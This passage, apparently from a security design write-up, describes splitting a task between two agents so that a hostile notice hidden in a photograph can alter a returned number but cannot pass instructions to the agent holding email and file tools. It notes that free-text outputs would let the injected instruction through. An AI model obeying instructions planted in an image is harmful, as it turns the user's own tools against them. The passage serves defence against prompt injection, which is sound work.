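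The host can also divide the work between two agents. One sees the photograph and has only the sandbox, and the other has the email and file tools but never sees the photograph. If the host accepts only a number from the first agent, a hostile notice in the photograph can change that number but can't pass on an instruction. This works for prices, counts and measurements, but not for descriptions or transcripts, because free text can carry the notice's instruction to the second agent.
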